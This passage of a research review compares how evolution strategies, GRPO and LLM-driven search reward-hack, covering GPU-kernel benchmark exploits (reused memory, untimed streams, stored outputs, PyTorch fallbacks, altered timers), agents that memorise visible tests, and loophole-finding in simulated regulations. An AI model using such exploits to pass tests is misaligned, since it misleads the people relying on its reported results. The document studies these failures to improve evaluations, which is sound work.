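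A commenter suggested measuring it by plotting the reward around hacking solutions as the noise grows. The GRPO models that produced nonsense are well suited to this. An experimenter could add noise of size 0.001 to them and to honest models with similar rewards, then see which group loses more reward. If the neighbourhood explanation is right, the hacking models should lose more. The test would need no further training. If the hacking models didn't lose more, the explanation would have little support, because Dailey and colleagues have already shown that ES can leave a model at a point where noise greatly lowers its score.

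### Changes to the rest of the model

Qiu and colleagues take low KL divergence as a sign that a model has kept what it learned before. They measured it on the eight test questions, which are as simple as "How many days are in a week?" Three 2026 studies of how ES affects a model's other abilities all found that it moves the weights much further than GRPO does, but they disagree about how much it damages those abilities.

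In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained four models on mathematics problems and also tested them on other subjects. The table shows their results alongside those of the two earlier studies.

| Study | Training data | Weight change under ES, relative to GRPO | Other abilities after ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* | 200 Countdown problems | About 1,000 times | Accuracy at choosing sensible endings for short passages fell by about 10% |
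| Hoy and colleagues | 200 examples for each of four tasks, one task after another | 87 to 107 times | General knowledge fell by 3.7 points, and instruction-following rose by 2.2 |
| Ba and colleagues | Larger sets of mathematics problems | 41 to 44 times | Mostly unchanged |

In the Countdown study, ES had nearly reached its best score by about 200 iterations, but the model kept getting worse at the other task as training continued. GRPO's accuracy on that task stayed stable. Hoy and colleagues also found that with 300 ES iterations per task, the model lost much of what it had learned on earlier tasks, so they reduced the number to 100.

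Hoy and colleagues also compared KL divergence directly, with GRPO's penalty switched off. On Countdown, the first task, ES changed the model's output slightly less than GRPO did, as in the conciseness experiment, but this did not hold on other tasks. Training on mathematics shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 under ES and by 0.01 under GRPO. The low KL divergence in the conciseness experiment may therefore be specific to that task or to the questions used to measure it.

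These runs also show that GRPO can work without a KL penalty when the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, since it raised test accuracy on all four tasks without one. In the conciseness experiment, the missing penalty allowed hacking because the reward did not measure correctness.

Ba and colleagues blame the forgetting on overfitting to small training sets rather than on how far the weights move. When they undid most of ES's weight changes, keeping only the largest, the models kept most of their gains, so much of the movement seems to have little effect. But part of their evidence that ES preserves other abilities comes from a run in which the model learned almost nothing. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from the conciseness experiment, ES lowered accuracy on the problems it was supposed to improve from 91.8% to 91.0%.

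If small training sets are the problem, the conciseness experiment is an extreme case, because it had only two training questions. Its ES models may have kept answering simple questions sensibly while getting worse at other things. This would not be reward hacking, but such forgetting could also remove guardrails, so the lack of nonsense answers is weaker evidence that the guardrails stayed intact.

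Neither the size of the weight change nor the KL divergence predicts which models hacked the reward. GRPO changes the weights far less than ES does, but only GRPO produced nonsense. GRPO with a penalty of 0.0167 had the highest average KL divergence in the conciseness table but produced no nonsense.

Ba and colleagues report another difference that may matter more. GRPO training tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer responses. To measure this, they drew several responses to each problem and counted it as solved if at least one was correct. With 16 and 32 responses, GRPO did worse than the untrained model in 15 of 18 comparisons. ES usually kept a wider range of answers. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) studies the same kind of coverage for ES and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

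A model that has narrowed its responses to nonsense would rarely sample a sensible answer for GRPO to reinforce. Narrowing could therefore make GRPO's exploits harder to undo, even if both methods were equally likely to find them. It could also explain why GRPO's results varied so much between runs, since different runs might settle on different answers. But both studies measured correct answers rather than exploits, so this is a guess.

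### Training on rewards with a known exploit

The most useful next experiment would be to run ES on a reward where an exploit is known to score higher than honest behaviour. The LessWrong post proposed this in 2025, suggesting an environment that OpenAI had used to study reward hacking. No one seems to have run this experiment since. Later comparisons of ES and GRPO mostly use mathematics, reading or science questions and score the answers for correctness.

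*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an environment that would suit this comparison. The paper trains models with GRPO against a flawed verifier, a program that accepts some wrong answers as correct. Before GRPO, the models had learned from a mixture of examples and already gave many wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Training lasted 20 rounds and used only 320 responses in total.

| Share of answers, averaged over five runs | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
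|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Actually correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All five runs showed the same pattern, and so did models that started from a different mixture of examples. These results are much stronger evidence of hacking than a few runs with odd symbols, because they include a count of wrong answers and a result for every run.

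Running ES here would also test the two explanations separately. In the starting model, 39% of answers were already wrong but accepted, so GRPO did not need a lucky random token to discover the exploit. Greedy decoding would give ES little protection, because the most probable answer to many questions is likely to be wrong but accepted. If ES still avoided the exploit, that would be good evidence for the neighbourhood explanation. But ES seems more likely to exploit the verifier too, because a behaviour that common in the starting model probably survives small changes to the weights.

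### The reversal between robots and language models

Robots trained with ES stood still and collected the upright bonus under settings where robots trained with PPO learned to walk. With the conciseness reward, language models trained with GRPO sometimes produced nonsense, while those trained with ES did not. PPO and GRPO are closely related reinforcement learning methods, yet ES exploited the reward more than PPO in the first case and less than GRPO in the second.

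The search view can account for both results. Strong action noise disrupts a posture that a robot must hold for a whole episode, but it easily produces the one odd token that can start nonsense text. Milano and Nolfi made the first half of this argument about robots, and Qiu and colleagues made the second half about language models. The argument is stronger because one idea covers both cases, although researchers proposed each half after seeing the result it explains.

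The noise is not the only possible explanation, because the experiments differ in other ways too. The robots' networks started from random weights and had to learn to walk. The language model could already answer the questions, so an optimizer only had to preserve that ability. The language model is also far larger than the robots' networks.

In both environments, the best honest behaviour scores at least as well as the exploit, so an optimizer can get stuck on either exploit before it reaches the best score. The environment view's clearest prediction is about exploits that score higher than any honest behaviour, and there is no comparison of ES with GRPO on such exploits to weigh against the verifier experiment.

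ES exploited the conciseness reward less than reinforcement learning did but exploited the upright bonus more, so no general ranking of optimizers by how much they exploit fits both cases. The order can also change within a single environment. TD3 learned to walk with a bonus of 1 and stood still with a bonus of 5, and GRPO stopped producing nonsense when its penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.0167. The claim that ES is inherently less susceptible to reward hacking than gradient-based methods is therefore false as a general statement. The conciseness experiment shows only that ES with greedy decoding avoided one exploit on one model, and GRPO also avoided that exploit with a small penalty.

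## GPU code: evolutionary search and reinforcement learning on one benchmark

LLM-driven search, unlike ES and GRPO, does not change the language model's weights. Researchers have tried both reinforcement learning and LLM-driven search for writing fast code for graphics processing units (GPUs), often on the same benchmark. Both methods have produced programs that exploited the test code.

### How KernelBench scores a program

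A GPU does thousands of small calculations at once, and a program written for it is called a *kernel*. Most AI researchers use PyTorch, a Python library whose operations call ready-made kernels, instead of writing their own. A specialist can often write faster kernels, for example by merging several operations into one so that the GPU doesn't have to store the intermediate results.

KernelBench, which researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2025, tests whether a language model can write fast GPU code. Its 250 main tasks comprise 100 single operations (such as multiplying two matrices), 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 complete neural networks. For each task, the model receives a working PyTorch version, called the reference, and writes a replacement, usually in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. The test code runs both versions on random inputs and, if the outputs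 agree within a small tolerance, compares the speed of the two versions.

Reinforcement learning needs a single number that combines correctness and speed. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model of that name on 180 of the tasks with the score

$$S = \begin{cases} 0.3 + T_{\text{ref}}/T_{\text{new}} & \text{if the output is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

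where $T_{\text{ref}}$ and $T_{\text{new}}$ are the running times of the reference and the new program. A correct program that runs at half the speed of PyTorch earns 0.8, and one that runs at twice the speed earns 2.3.

### Leftover memory and hidden work

Two flaws in KernelBench's test code matter most for comparing optimizers. The first arises because PyTorch can reuse freed GPU memory without erasing it. KernelBench ran the reference just before the tested program, so the tested program could receive a block of memory that still held the correct answer. If the program then wrote nothing, the test code would read the reference's answer and accept it.

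The other flaw was that the test code timed only the GPU's main *stream*. Streams are queues of work, and a GPU can process several at once. If a program put its calculation on a second stream, the main stream finished almost immediately and the clock stopped while the GPU was still working. For example, if a calculation takes 2 milliseconds (ms) and handing it to another stream takes 0.1 ms, the measured time would be 0.1 ms, a 20-fold speedup, even though the calculation is no faster.

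Both exploits can arise in ordinary programs. The memory flaw rewards a common kind of bug, in which a program reserves space for its output but doesn't fill it. Using several streams is a normal way to speed up GPU code. Many different programs would therefore benefit from each flaw, so both the environment view and the search view predict that evolution and reinforcement learning will find them.

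### The memory flaw in evolution and in reinforcement learning

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search in which language models translate PyTorch code into CUDA and then keep rewriting the fastest versions. Sakana claimed that the resulting code ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch. Its language models included DeepSeek R1 and several of OpenAI's reasoning models (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*).

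Outsiders who examined the programs could not confirm the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the search had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code". This let some programs avoid the correctness check.

Baronio and colleagues found a memory flaw that let the tested program reuse the reference's output as its own, so a program that calculated only part of the answer would still pass. They fixed this by running the tested program before the reference.

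These are probably the same flaw. Both let programs use memory to get past the correctness check, and both teams worked with KernelBench. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* lists the common hacks the benchmark's maintainers have seen, and the only one involving leftover memory is a program that does nothing and gets credit for the reference's output. The maintainers also thank Sakana and Cognition, where Kevin's developers worked, for helping to reveal the benchmark's limitations.

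However, Sakana's description is too brief to confirm the match, because programs can also exploit memory in other ways, such as storing an old output and returning it later. Sakana's revised report, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, attributes the exploits to loopholes in existing benchmarks and introduces robust-kbench, a replacement that tests programs under more varied conditions.

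Baronio and colleagues call the recycled output a hack, but they do not report how often their models used it or whether any model learned to use it during training. The evidence therefore shows that evolution exploited a memory flaw and that the reinforcement learning team found what is probably the same flaw in its own test code, but not that both optimizers found the same exploit.

### Programs that leave the work to PyTorch

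Baronio and colleagues did see their models learn a simpler exploit. In early experiments, a seven-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. Sometimes it wrote a broken kernel and added a fallback that called PyTorch when the kernel failed. It also wrote programs that just inherited the reference's code.

Copying the reference scores well because the copy is always correct and runs at PyTorch's speed. It scores 1.3, while a genuine kernel at half that speed scores 0.8 and a broken one scores nothing. The copy is a local optimum, like standing still for the robot that gets a bonus for staying upright. A very fast kernel would score higher, but the model would first have to write kernels that are broken or slow.

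GRPO then amplifies the exploit. Kevin's developers point out that when a model can't solve a task, the hacked programs may be the only ones that earn any reward, so GRPO gives them a large advantage.

Switching to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters reduced the problem but did not remove it. On tasks that combined a heavy operation with a few light ones, the stronger model wrote kernels for the light ones and left the heavy one to PyTorch. The researchers therefore gave zero reward to any program that used PyTorch's ready-made functions.

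They trained without a KL penalty. A small one would probably have done less to prevent the exploit here than in the conciseness experiment, because the starting model would call PyTorch anyway.

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) saw the same kind of exploit in a much stronger model. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, they used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, another language for GPU programming, and tested it on an extended KernelBench with 264 tasks. They describe six hacks, and in most of them PyTorch still does the computation. In one, PyTorch computes the answer and the custom kernel only copies it. In another, the kernel adds zero to the data. In a third, the program contains a custom kernel but never calls it.

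Whether these count as one flaw or several depends on how the test is fixed. Tehrani and colleagues first check automatically that the program's main code refers to a custom kernel. This catches programs that define a kernel and never mention it again, but not programs whose kernel copies the answer, so they also have a language model check the code for cheating. If the test could instead confirm that the custom kernel did the substantial work, it would catch most of the six at once.

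None of the six uses leftover memory or hidden streams. One reason may be that Tehrani and colleagues pass the speedup through a function that levels off at 1, so very large speedups earn little extra reward.

| Measured speedup | Kevin's score | Reward for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.90 |
| 18 | 18.3 | 1.00 |

A false 18-fold speedup counts for more than five times as much as a real threefold one under Kevin's score, but only about 11% more under the reward for GPT-5. Two reinforcement learning runs on similar tasks can therefore find different exploits because their rewards differ, even if they search in much the same way.

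### The timing flaw in CUDA-L1

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest count of an exploit under reinforcement learning. The team trained a language model with GRPO and also showed it earlier programs with their scores, so the method borrows from evolutionary search. In their first training runs, 82 of the 250 programs put work on extra streams that the test code didn't time, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. If the other 168 programs had averaged a threefold speedup, the 82 would have had to average about 49-fold to produce that figure.

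Instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop this, so the researchers changed the timing code to wait for every stream. With their final test code, the average speedup was 3.12 and the median was 1.42.

The model found other exploits too. Some programs shrank the task, for example by reducing the number of inputs to process at once. Others stored an output and returned it when a new input arrived at the same memory address. The stored output should usually fail the correctness check, but it was occasionally close enough to the correct output for the new input to pass.

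In another exploit, the program returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the test code compared the outputs, after the timer had stopped. GitHub users discovered this exploit, which suggests the developers' checks had missed it.

Li and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search on the same 250 tasks. They showed a language model up to four high-scoring programs at a time and asked for a better one. The average speedup ranged from 1.18 to 1.41 across four models, and they report no exploits.

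This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of evolution and reinforcement learning on KernelBench. If a third of the evolved programs had gained as much from the timing flaw as the trained model's programs apparently did, the average would have been above 16. Either the evolutionary search missed the flaw, or it ran on test code that no longer had it. The latter seems more likely, because the comparison uses the final, corrected results for reinforcement learning. The absence of exploits is therefore little evidence about how evolution behaves.

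### Agents with no extra training

None of this requires reinforcement learning on GPU code. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe an NVIDIA benchmark with its own set of 235 problems, taken from 124 AI models. They used a form of LLM-driven search to set a standard for each problem. They ran several language-model agents at once, collected the valid programs, and gave them to the next round of agents to improve.

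The checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for reward hacking.

| Exploit | Rejected submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than the task requires | 259 |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 |
| Putting work on untimed streams | 100 |
| Returning a stored output | 67 |
| Other exploits | 29 |

The largest category, lower precision, is also the most debatable. Lower precision makes a program faster but introduces small errors, and Lin and colleagues allow it when the data types match and the result stays within a tight tolerance. Excluding this category, about 8% of submissions were hacks. These figures include only the hacks that the checks caught.

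One of the timing exploits could easily have started as a mistake. A program recorded its sequence of GPU operations to replay them quickly, but the recording missed the main kernel, which had gone to a different stream. The kernel ran once during recording and produced the right answer, and each timed replay then did nothing. Selecting for speed will favour such a program whether or not the agent understood what it had written.

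Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *SpecBench* and report much higher rates. The paper includes their earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which ran agents for 100 steps on 43 KernelBench tasks. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a full training run for a neural network. They counted it as a hack if it was faster than PyTorch in isolation but failed in the training run or didn't speed it up. By this measure, 73.8% of the optimizations were hacks.

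Some of these were probably legitimate improvements. If an operation takes up 1% of training time, a kernel that runs it 1.5 times as fast shortens training by only about 0.3%, which random variation in timing could hide. But the category also includes kernels that gained speed by breaking the gradient calculation that training needs, or by working only for a narrow range of input sizes.

The study's five agent configurations all use the same optimizer, a tree search that repeatedly extends promising programs. They differ only in whether and when the language model reviews its recent work for signs of reward hacking.

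| When the model reviews its work | Share of KernelBench optimizations counted as hacks |
|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% |
| Whenever the visible score reaches a new best | 59.1% |

The rates differ, but not consistently. Reviews would be unlikely to help at 15% but not at 10% or 20%, so some of the variation may be chance. Without reviews, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate of the three models tested, at 70.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest, at 84.0%. These comparisons can't show whether reinforcement learning would have led to more or less hacking than tree search.

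The share of tasks with an apparent speedup exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps and by 57.8 after 100. This fits the environment view's prediction that an optimizer with a larger budget will exploit more flaws.

The main SpecBench experiments do compare search methods, but on large programming projects instead of GPU code. Agents could see tests of individual features but not the held-out tests that combined those features. The experiments compared tree search with two methods that revise a single program step by step. One always returns the latest version, and the other keeps the version with the best score on the visible tests.

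No method was consistently the most prone to hacking. With OpenAI's Codex, the gap between visible and hidden scores was largest when the search revised one program and kept the best version. With OpenCode, an open-source agent, it was largest under tree search. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points under all three methods. Most of the gap came from features that didn't work together, and deliberate exploits were rare.

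But the search method could still determine which exploit survived. On a task to write a C compiler, tree search produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then produced a program that recognized the visible tests and returned stored answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it because only the visible score counted.

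### Less hacking along a line of self-improved agents

Changing the search code can reduce hacking even when the optimizer still sees a flawed score. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026) ran a system that repeatedly rewrote a research agent's code. This code controls which programs the agent builds on and what it puts in its prompts. The system kept a rewrite if the new agent did better on hidden tests, none of which involved GPU kernels.

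The researchers then tested three agents from this line on KernelBench tasks, again comparing isolated speed with full training runs. They scored 38 combinations of a kernel and a training run.

| Agent | Hacking rate | Approximate number of the 38 cases |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 55% | 21 |
| After 47 steps | 39% | 15 |
| After 85 steps | 32% | 12 |
| Designed by human engineers | 39% | 15 |

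These numbers are small, and several cases can involve the same kernel. The last self-improved agent and the human-designed one differ by only about three cases. The drop from 21 to 12 is less likely to be due to chance.

Different search procedures exploited the same score to different degrees, but this supports the search view only if the difference came from how they searched. The last agent also had a new instruction in its prompts to prefer robust solutions, with a reminder that its programs would be judged on hidden tests. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which change reduced the hacking. If the instruction did, the result is more about what the agents knew of the scoring than about how they searched. The system had also favoured agents whose programs did well on hidden tests, which could have selected against overfitting to visible scores in general.

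### Which optimizer found which flaw

The table below covers the systems whose developers describe particular exploits. "Not looked for" means the developers describe no check that would have caught the exploit. "Not found" means a language model or human reviewer looked for cheating in general and the developers report no case of the exploit. "Unknown" means Sakana's statement about its February 2025 system does not cover the exploit.

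| Flaw | AI CUDA Engineer (evolution) | Kevin (RL) | CUDA-L1 (RL) | GPT-5 (RL) | SOL-ExecBench agents (search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover output memory | Probably found | Flaw present, use unclear | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Work on untimed streams | Unknown | Not looked for | Found | Not found | Found |
| Stored outputs | Unknown | Not looked for | Found | Not found | Found |
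| Calculation delayed until after timing | Unknown | Not looked for | Found by outside users | Not found | Found |
| PyTorch does the work | Unknown | Found | Not looked for | Found | Allowed by the rules |
| Task made smaller | Unknown | Not looked for | Found | Not found | Not found |
| Lower precision | Unknown | Not looked for | Not found | Not found | Found |
| Altered timing functions | Unknown | Not looked for | Not found | Not found | Found |

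CUDA-L1, which used reinforcement learning, and the SOL-ExecBench agents, which searched without training, show the strongest agreement. Both produced programs that ran work on untimed streams to hide it from the timer, returned stored outputs or delayed the calculation. The flaws are narrow and the programs exploited them in similar ways. But the two systems worked on different problems with different test code, and both relied on language models with extensive prior knowledge of GPU programming. Both also represented candidates as program text, so the agreement is evidence about update rules but not about representations.

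The PyTorch row shows that whether a behaviour counts as an exploit depends on the task's rules. Leaving the work to PyTorch was an exploit for Kevin, whose task was to write CUDA. The SOL-ExecBench agents had to use PyTorch and standard Python packages, so the same behaviour was expected.

### What "not found" means when the tests keep changing

The "found" entries are more reliable than the "not found" ones, because an optimizer can't find a flaw that someone has already repaired. Kevin's developers ran the tested program first, which removed the leftover answer. CUDA-L1's developers made the clock wait for all streams and increased the random inputs in the correctness check from 5 to 1,000. SOL-ExecBench prepares the reference outputs separately, which probably rules out the memory flaw, and it shifts the memory addresses between runs so that programs can't use them to recognize old inputs.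 So each team ran its optimizer in a different environment, even when the tasks came from KernelBench.

Once one team reports an exploit, the next team fixes the flaw before running its own optimizer. The first optimizer run on a benchmark will therefore appear to find exploits that later ones miss, even if all of them would have found the same exploits in the original test code. Stanford Scaling Intelligence adds that new exploits keep appearing after each repair and are often harder to detect, so later optimizers may also appear to exploit the benchmark less than they do.

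Some changes unrelated to cheating affect how much apparent speedup an exploit produces. Many of the original tasks were so small that starting a kernel took up much of the measured time, so the maintainers made them larger. One simple operation went from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms. Suppose a kernel that does nothing takes 0.01 ms to start. If it passed the correctness check, its apparent speedup would have been 1.3 on the original task and about 700 on the larger one. The larger tasks measure legitimate kernels better, but if the memory flaw is still open, they also make the apparent speedup from doing nothing far larger.

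The tasks also changed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, removed 43 tasks from its own version of KernelBench. Some of these had the same output for every input, so a program could pass by returning a constant. The KernelBench maintainers and Tehrani and colleagues also repaired or removed tasks with trivial solutions. An optimizer that never returns constants on the newer tasks might well have done so on the old ones.

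Researchers can detect any exploit that produces an impossibly fast time by comparing that time with the hardware's limit. For example, an NVIDIA H100 chip needs at least 0.138 ms to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, given the number of calculations and the chip's maximum rate. A program that appears to finish sooner must be skipping work, hiding it from the clock or doing a different calculation. Researchers could apply this check to old results without knowing which exploit to look for, but it would miss exploits that produce times a very good kernel could achieve.

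A fair comparison would start evolutionary search and GRPO from the same language model, give them the same number of programs to test, and run both on the original KernelBench, with its flaws unrepaired. The experimenter could then retest each passing program with one repair switched on at a time to identify any flaw it used. The test code for each repair already exists, but no published study has used it to compare the two methods in this way.

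## Simulated regulations: four search methods against a list of known loopholes

Nobody knew in advance which flaws KernelBench contained, so nobody could say what share an optimizer had missed. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* comes closer to measuring that share with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated environments, each with a list of known loopholes. In each environment, a language model writes plans for earning as many points as possible under a set of regulations. The researchers ran four search methods, each with a budget of 60 plans per environment.

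The 32 historical environments use real regulations, such as the US rule on when company insiders may sell shares, whose loopholes regulators later closed with amendments. The researchers removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. A method gets credit when one of its plans uses a loophole that an amendment closed. For the 20 synthetic environments, GPT-5.1 wrote new regulations around ten general types of loophole, and human annotators checked them. GPT-5.1 then rewrote each of these with a fictional setting, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, keeping the same points, constraints and hidden mechanics.

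### From a written plan to a score

The sample environment that the researchers wrote by hand is a regional school system that can inflate its graduation rate. Suppose 80 of a school's 100 pupils will graduate. If the school gets 15 of the others to leave, its reported rate rises from 80% to 94%, even though the same number of pupils graduate.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight language model, would write a plan for this school in ordinary text. It receives the regulation, the points for each outcome and the current constraints. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, simulates the plan's effects using a list of possible actions and a description of what they do, neither of which the first model receives. It identifies the actions that the plan would trigger and estimates results such as the reported graduation rate, the true rate and the cost. In a separate step, it adds up the points.

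Whenever a plan succeeds, Gemini-3-flash writes a new rule, called a patch, against the plan's loophole, and later prompts include that patch. In RL, a plan that breaks a patch gets a reward of 0. A valid plan gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far. It also gets up to 1 more for its rank among the plans in its group. A top-ranked plan that beats the best score by one point therefore earns as much as one that beats it a hundredfold.

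One of the four methods draws all its plans in a single pass, so patches never affect it. The other three each trigger their own patches, so they soon face different environments even when they start with the same regulation. The patches also stop these three from repeating their best exploits, so for them SocioHack measures how many different loopholes a method can find when each one closes after use. It does not show which exploit an optimizer would settle on if the rules stayed fixed, as they did for the robots that stood still.

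### Four ways to use 60 plans

| Method | How it produces plans | What changes during the search |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass sampling | Draws them all from the original prompt | Nothing |
| Repeated prompting | Asks again with the latest patches in the prompt | The prompt |
| Evolutionary prompting | Has a language model combine two high-scoring plans and edit the result | The stored plans |
| RL | Samples six plans in each of ten rounds, with the latest patches in the prompt | The prompt and the model's weights |

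The RL method is a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The main runs had no KL penalty.

All four methods start from the same language model and produce the same kind of text, so the comparison tests only whether exploits recur across update rules. One-pass sampling never uses a score to decide what to propose next, so it isn't an optimizer. It is a valuable control because any loophole it finds is one the model can write down without being optimized. Comparing repeated prompting with RL is also informative, since both work against a growing list of patches but only RL changes the weights.

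### Known loopholes in real regulations

Gemini-3-flash's third role is judge. Given an amendment and a list of plans, it decides which plans exploit the vulnerability that the amendment was meant to close. *Recall* is the share of amendments that at least one plan matches, averaged over the environments. *Precision* is the share of a method's plans that match at least one amendment.

| Method | Recall from the first plan | Recall from all plans | Precision |
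|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass sampling | 33.75% | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Repeated prompting | 31.87% | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 43.44% | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| RL | 44.37% | 61.25% | 90.85% |

All these recall figures are consistent with a list of ten amendments per environment, or 320 in total. If so, RL found 196 known loopholes, one-pass sampling 172, evolutionary prompting 171 and repeated prompting 137.

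RL found the most loopholes, but the control found 88% as many, so most of what RL rediscovered may have been easy for the starting model to find. Evolutionary prompting did no better than the control, and repeated prompting did worse, even though it was given the patches and had the same model and budget. The researchers conclude that the weight updates, rather than the patches alone, move the search into new areas. A long list of patches may also make it harder for an untrained model to write a valid plan.

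The first-plan figures cast doubt on how much of RL's lead came from learning. A single plan can match several amendments, because plans tend to combine many tactics. On average, RL's first successful plan already matched more than four out of ten amendments, which put RL 34 loopholes ahead of one-pass sampling. By the end, its lead had shrunk to 24. RL has not changed any weights in its first round, so plans from that round should be no better than those from plain sampling. Unless the first success usually came in a later round, much of RL's lead must have had a cause other than learning, such as chance or the way the methods order their plans.

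The researchers report one figure per method, with no spread between repeated runs. A side experiment gives a rough idea of that spread. When they retrained the model on the insider-trading rule with five strengths of KL penalty, recall was 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, with no trend. If a rerun typically changes recall in one environment by about 0.1, the average over 32 environments would change by about 2 percentage points. RL's final lead of 7.5 points over one-pass sampling is probably not just chance, but the one-loophole difference between sampling and evolution is too small to tell from chance.

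### The ranking on planted loopholes

RL's lead disappears in the environments with planted loopholes.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| RL | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Evolutionary prompting and RL practically tie on the synthetic set. On the fictional set, plain sampling finds the most known loopholes and RL is well behind. The researchers attribute these results to each environment being built around a single planted loophole. Once a method has found it, further searching adds little, whereas in a real regulation RL can move on to many separate gaps.

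This explains why RL gains less from its later rounds. It doesn't explain why one-pass sampling improved by 16 points between the synthetic and fictional sets, which have the same loopholes in different words. Realistic language may make the model more cautious. When the researchers asked it outright to hack a system, it refused much more often in the synthetic environments than in the fictional ones. It almost never refused the ordinary prompts, which only ask for a high score, but it may still have written more law-abiding plans when the setting sounded real. RL would train that caution away, which would fit RL's almost identical recall on the two sets. The judge may also match fictional plans more generously.

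An environment's wording can change which method looks best, even when the flaws stay the same. This counts somewhat against the environment view, at least for optimizers that depend on reading. Changing the names would not affect PPO training a robot, because PPO doesn't read them.

RL's weak result on the fictional set doesn't show that it can't find those loopholes. Models trained only on the historical environments did better on both planted sets than models trained directly on those sets, by more than 15 points at their best. That would put RL above every other method in the table, but the researchers chose the best checkpoint afterwards, and the other methods had no comparable chance to learn from the historical environments.

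### How many loopholes the methods share

Recall measures how many of the known loopholes each method found, but not whether the methods found the same ones. For example, if RL finds six of an environment's ten known loopholes and evolutionary prompting finds five, they must share at least one, because six plus five is more than ten, and they could share as many as five.

In general, if two methods find shares $a$ and $b$ of the list, the share that both find lies between

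$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(a,b).$$

RL found 61.25% of the 320 known loopholes and evolutionary prompting found 53.44%, so the two methods share between 47 and 171 of them (14.7% to 53.4%). An overlap of 47 would mean that together they found every known loophole, while an overlap of 171 would mean that RL found every known loophole that evolutionary prompting did. There could be no loophole that all four methods found.

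If the two methods' successes were unrelated, they would have about 33% of the listed loopholes in common. The real figure is probably higher, since a loophole that is easy for one method to find is likely to be easy for the other. If researchers know the overlap between two searches, they can use it to estimate how many exploits both have missed.

Recall figures for each environment would narrow the range of possible overlap. For example, if RL found nine of an environment's ten loopholes and evolution found eight, they would share at least seven. But the paper's appendices give results by environment only for RL, and only for a few environments, and they give no results by loophole for any method. The researchers withhold the individual plans because people could use them against rules that are still in force. They release only the environments and code for aggregate analysis. A table listing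 whether each method found each of the 320 loopholes would show the overlap without disclosing the plans.

Such a table should also include a second RL run, because one method may not find the same loopholes twice. In an airline ticket environment, one RL plan matched nine of the ten known loopholes, but an RL run with 100 rounds instead of ten found only seven. Either the runs found different loopholes or the matching is inconsistent. If two RL runs share only half of their loopholes, a similar overlap between RL and evolution would not be evidence that the method matters.

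### Differences in the kind of plan

Some indirect evidence suggests that RL and evolutionary prompting found different exploits. Gemini-3-flash rated plans from three of the methods for specificity, feasibility and harm, each on a scale of 1 to 4. The last column below gives the share of distinct plans that matched no known loophole. All figures are for the historical environments.

| Method | Specificity | Feasibility | Severity | No known match |
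|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prompting | 2.15 | 1.91 | 2.95 | 10.9% |
| Repeated prompting | 2.58 | 2.78 | 1.93 | 11.3% |
| RL | 2.59 | 2.80 | 1.93 | 12.8% |

The researchers emphasize that RL produced the most specific and feasible plans, but its lead over repeated prompting is only about 0.01. Evolutionary prompting stands out because its plans were vaguer, harder to carry out, and more damaging if they worked. The researchers think it drifted towards plans with invented institutional details.

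If that's right, some of the evolved plans may have exploited a flaw in the simulator rather than a gap in the regulation, scoring well even though they couldn't work in reality. Evolution keeps whatever scores highest, so it would preserve such plans. This would be a difference between two optimizers, but nobody has checked the high-scoring plans for it.

The last column shows the researchers' measure of novelty. RL scores highest in all three sets, with 34.2% on the synthetic set and 32.6% on the fictional one, where evolutionary prompting scores 10.8%. However, a plan counts as novel whenever it is valid and the judge finds no match for it, so it might use a new loophole or none at all. The researchers say that novelty needs a separate feasibility check.

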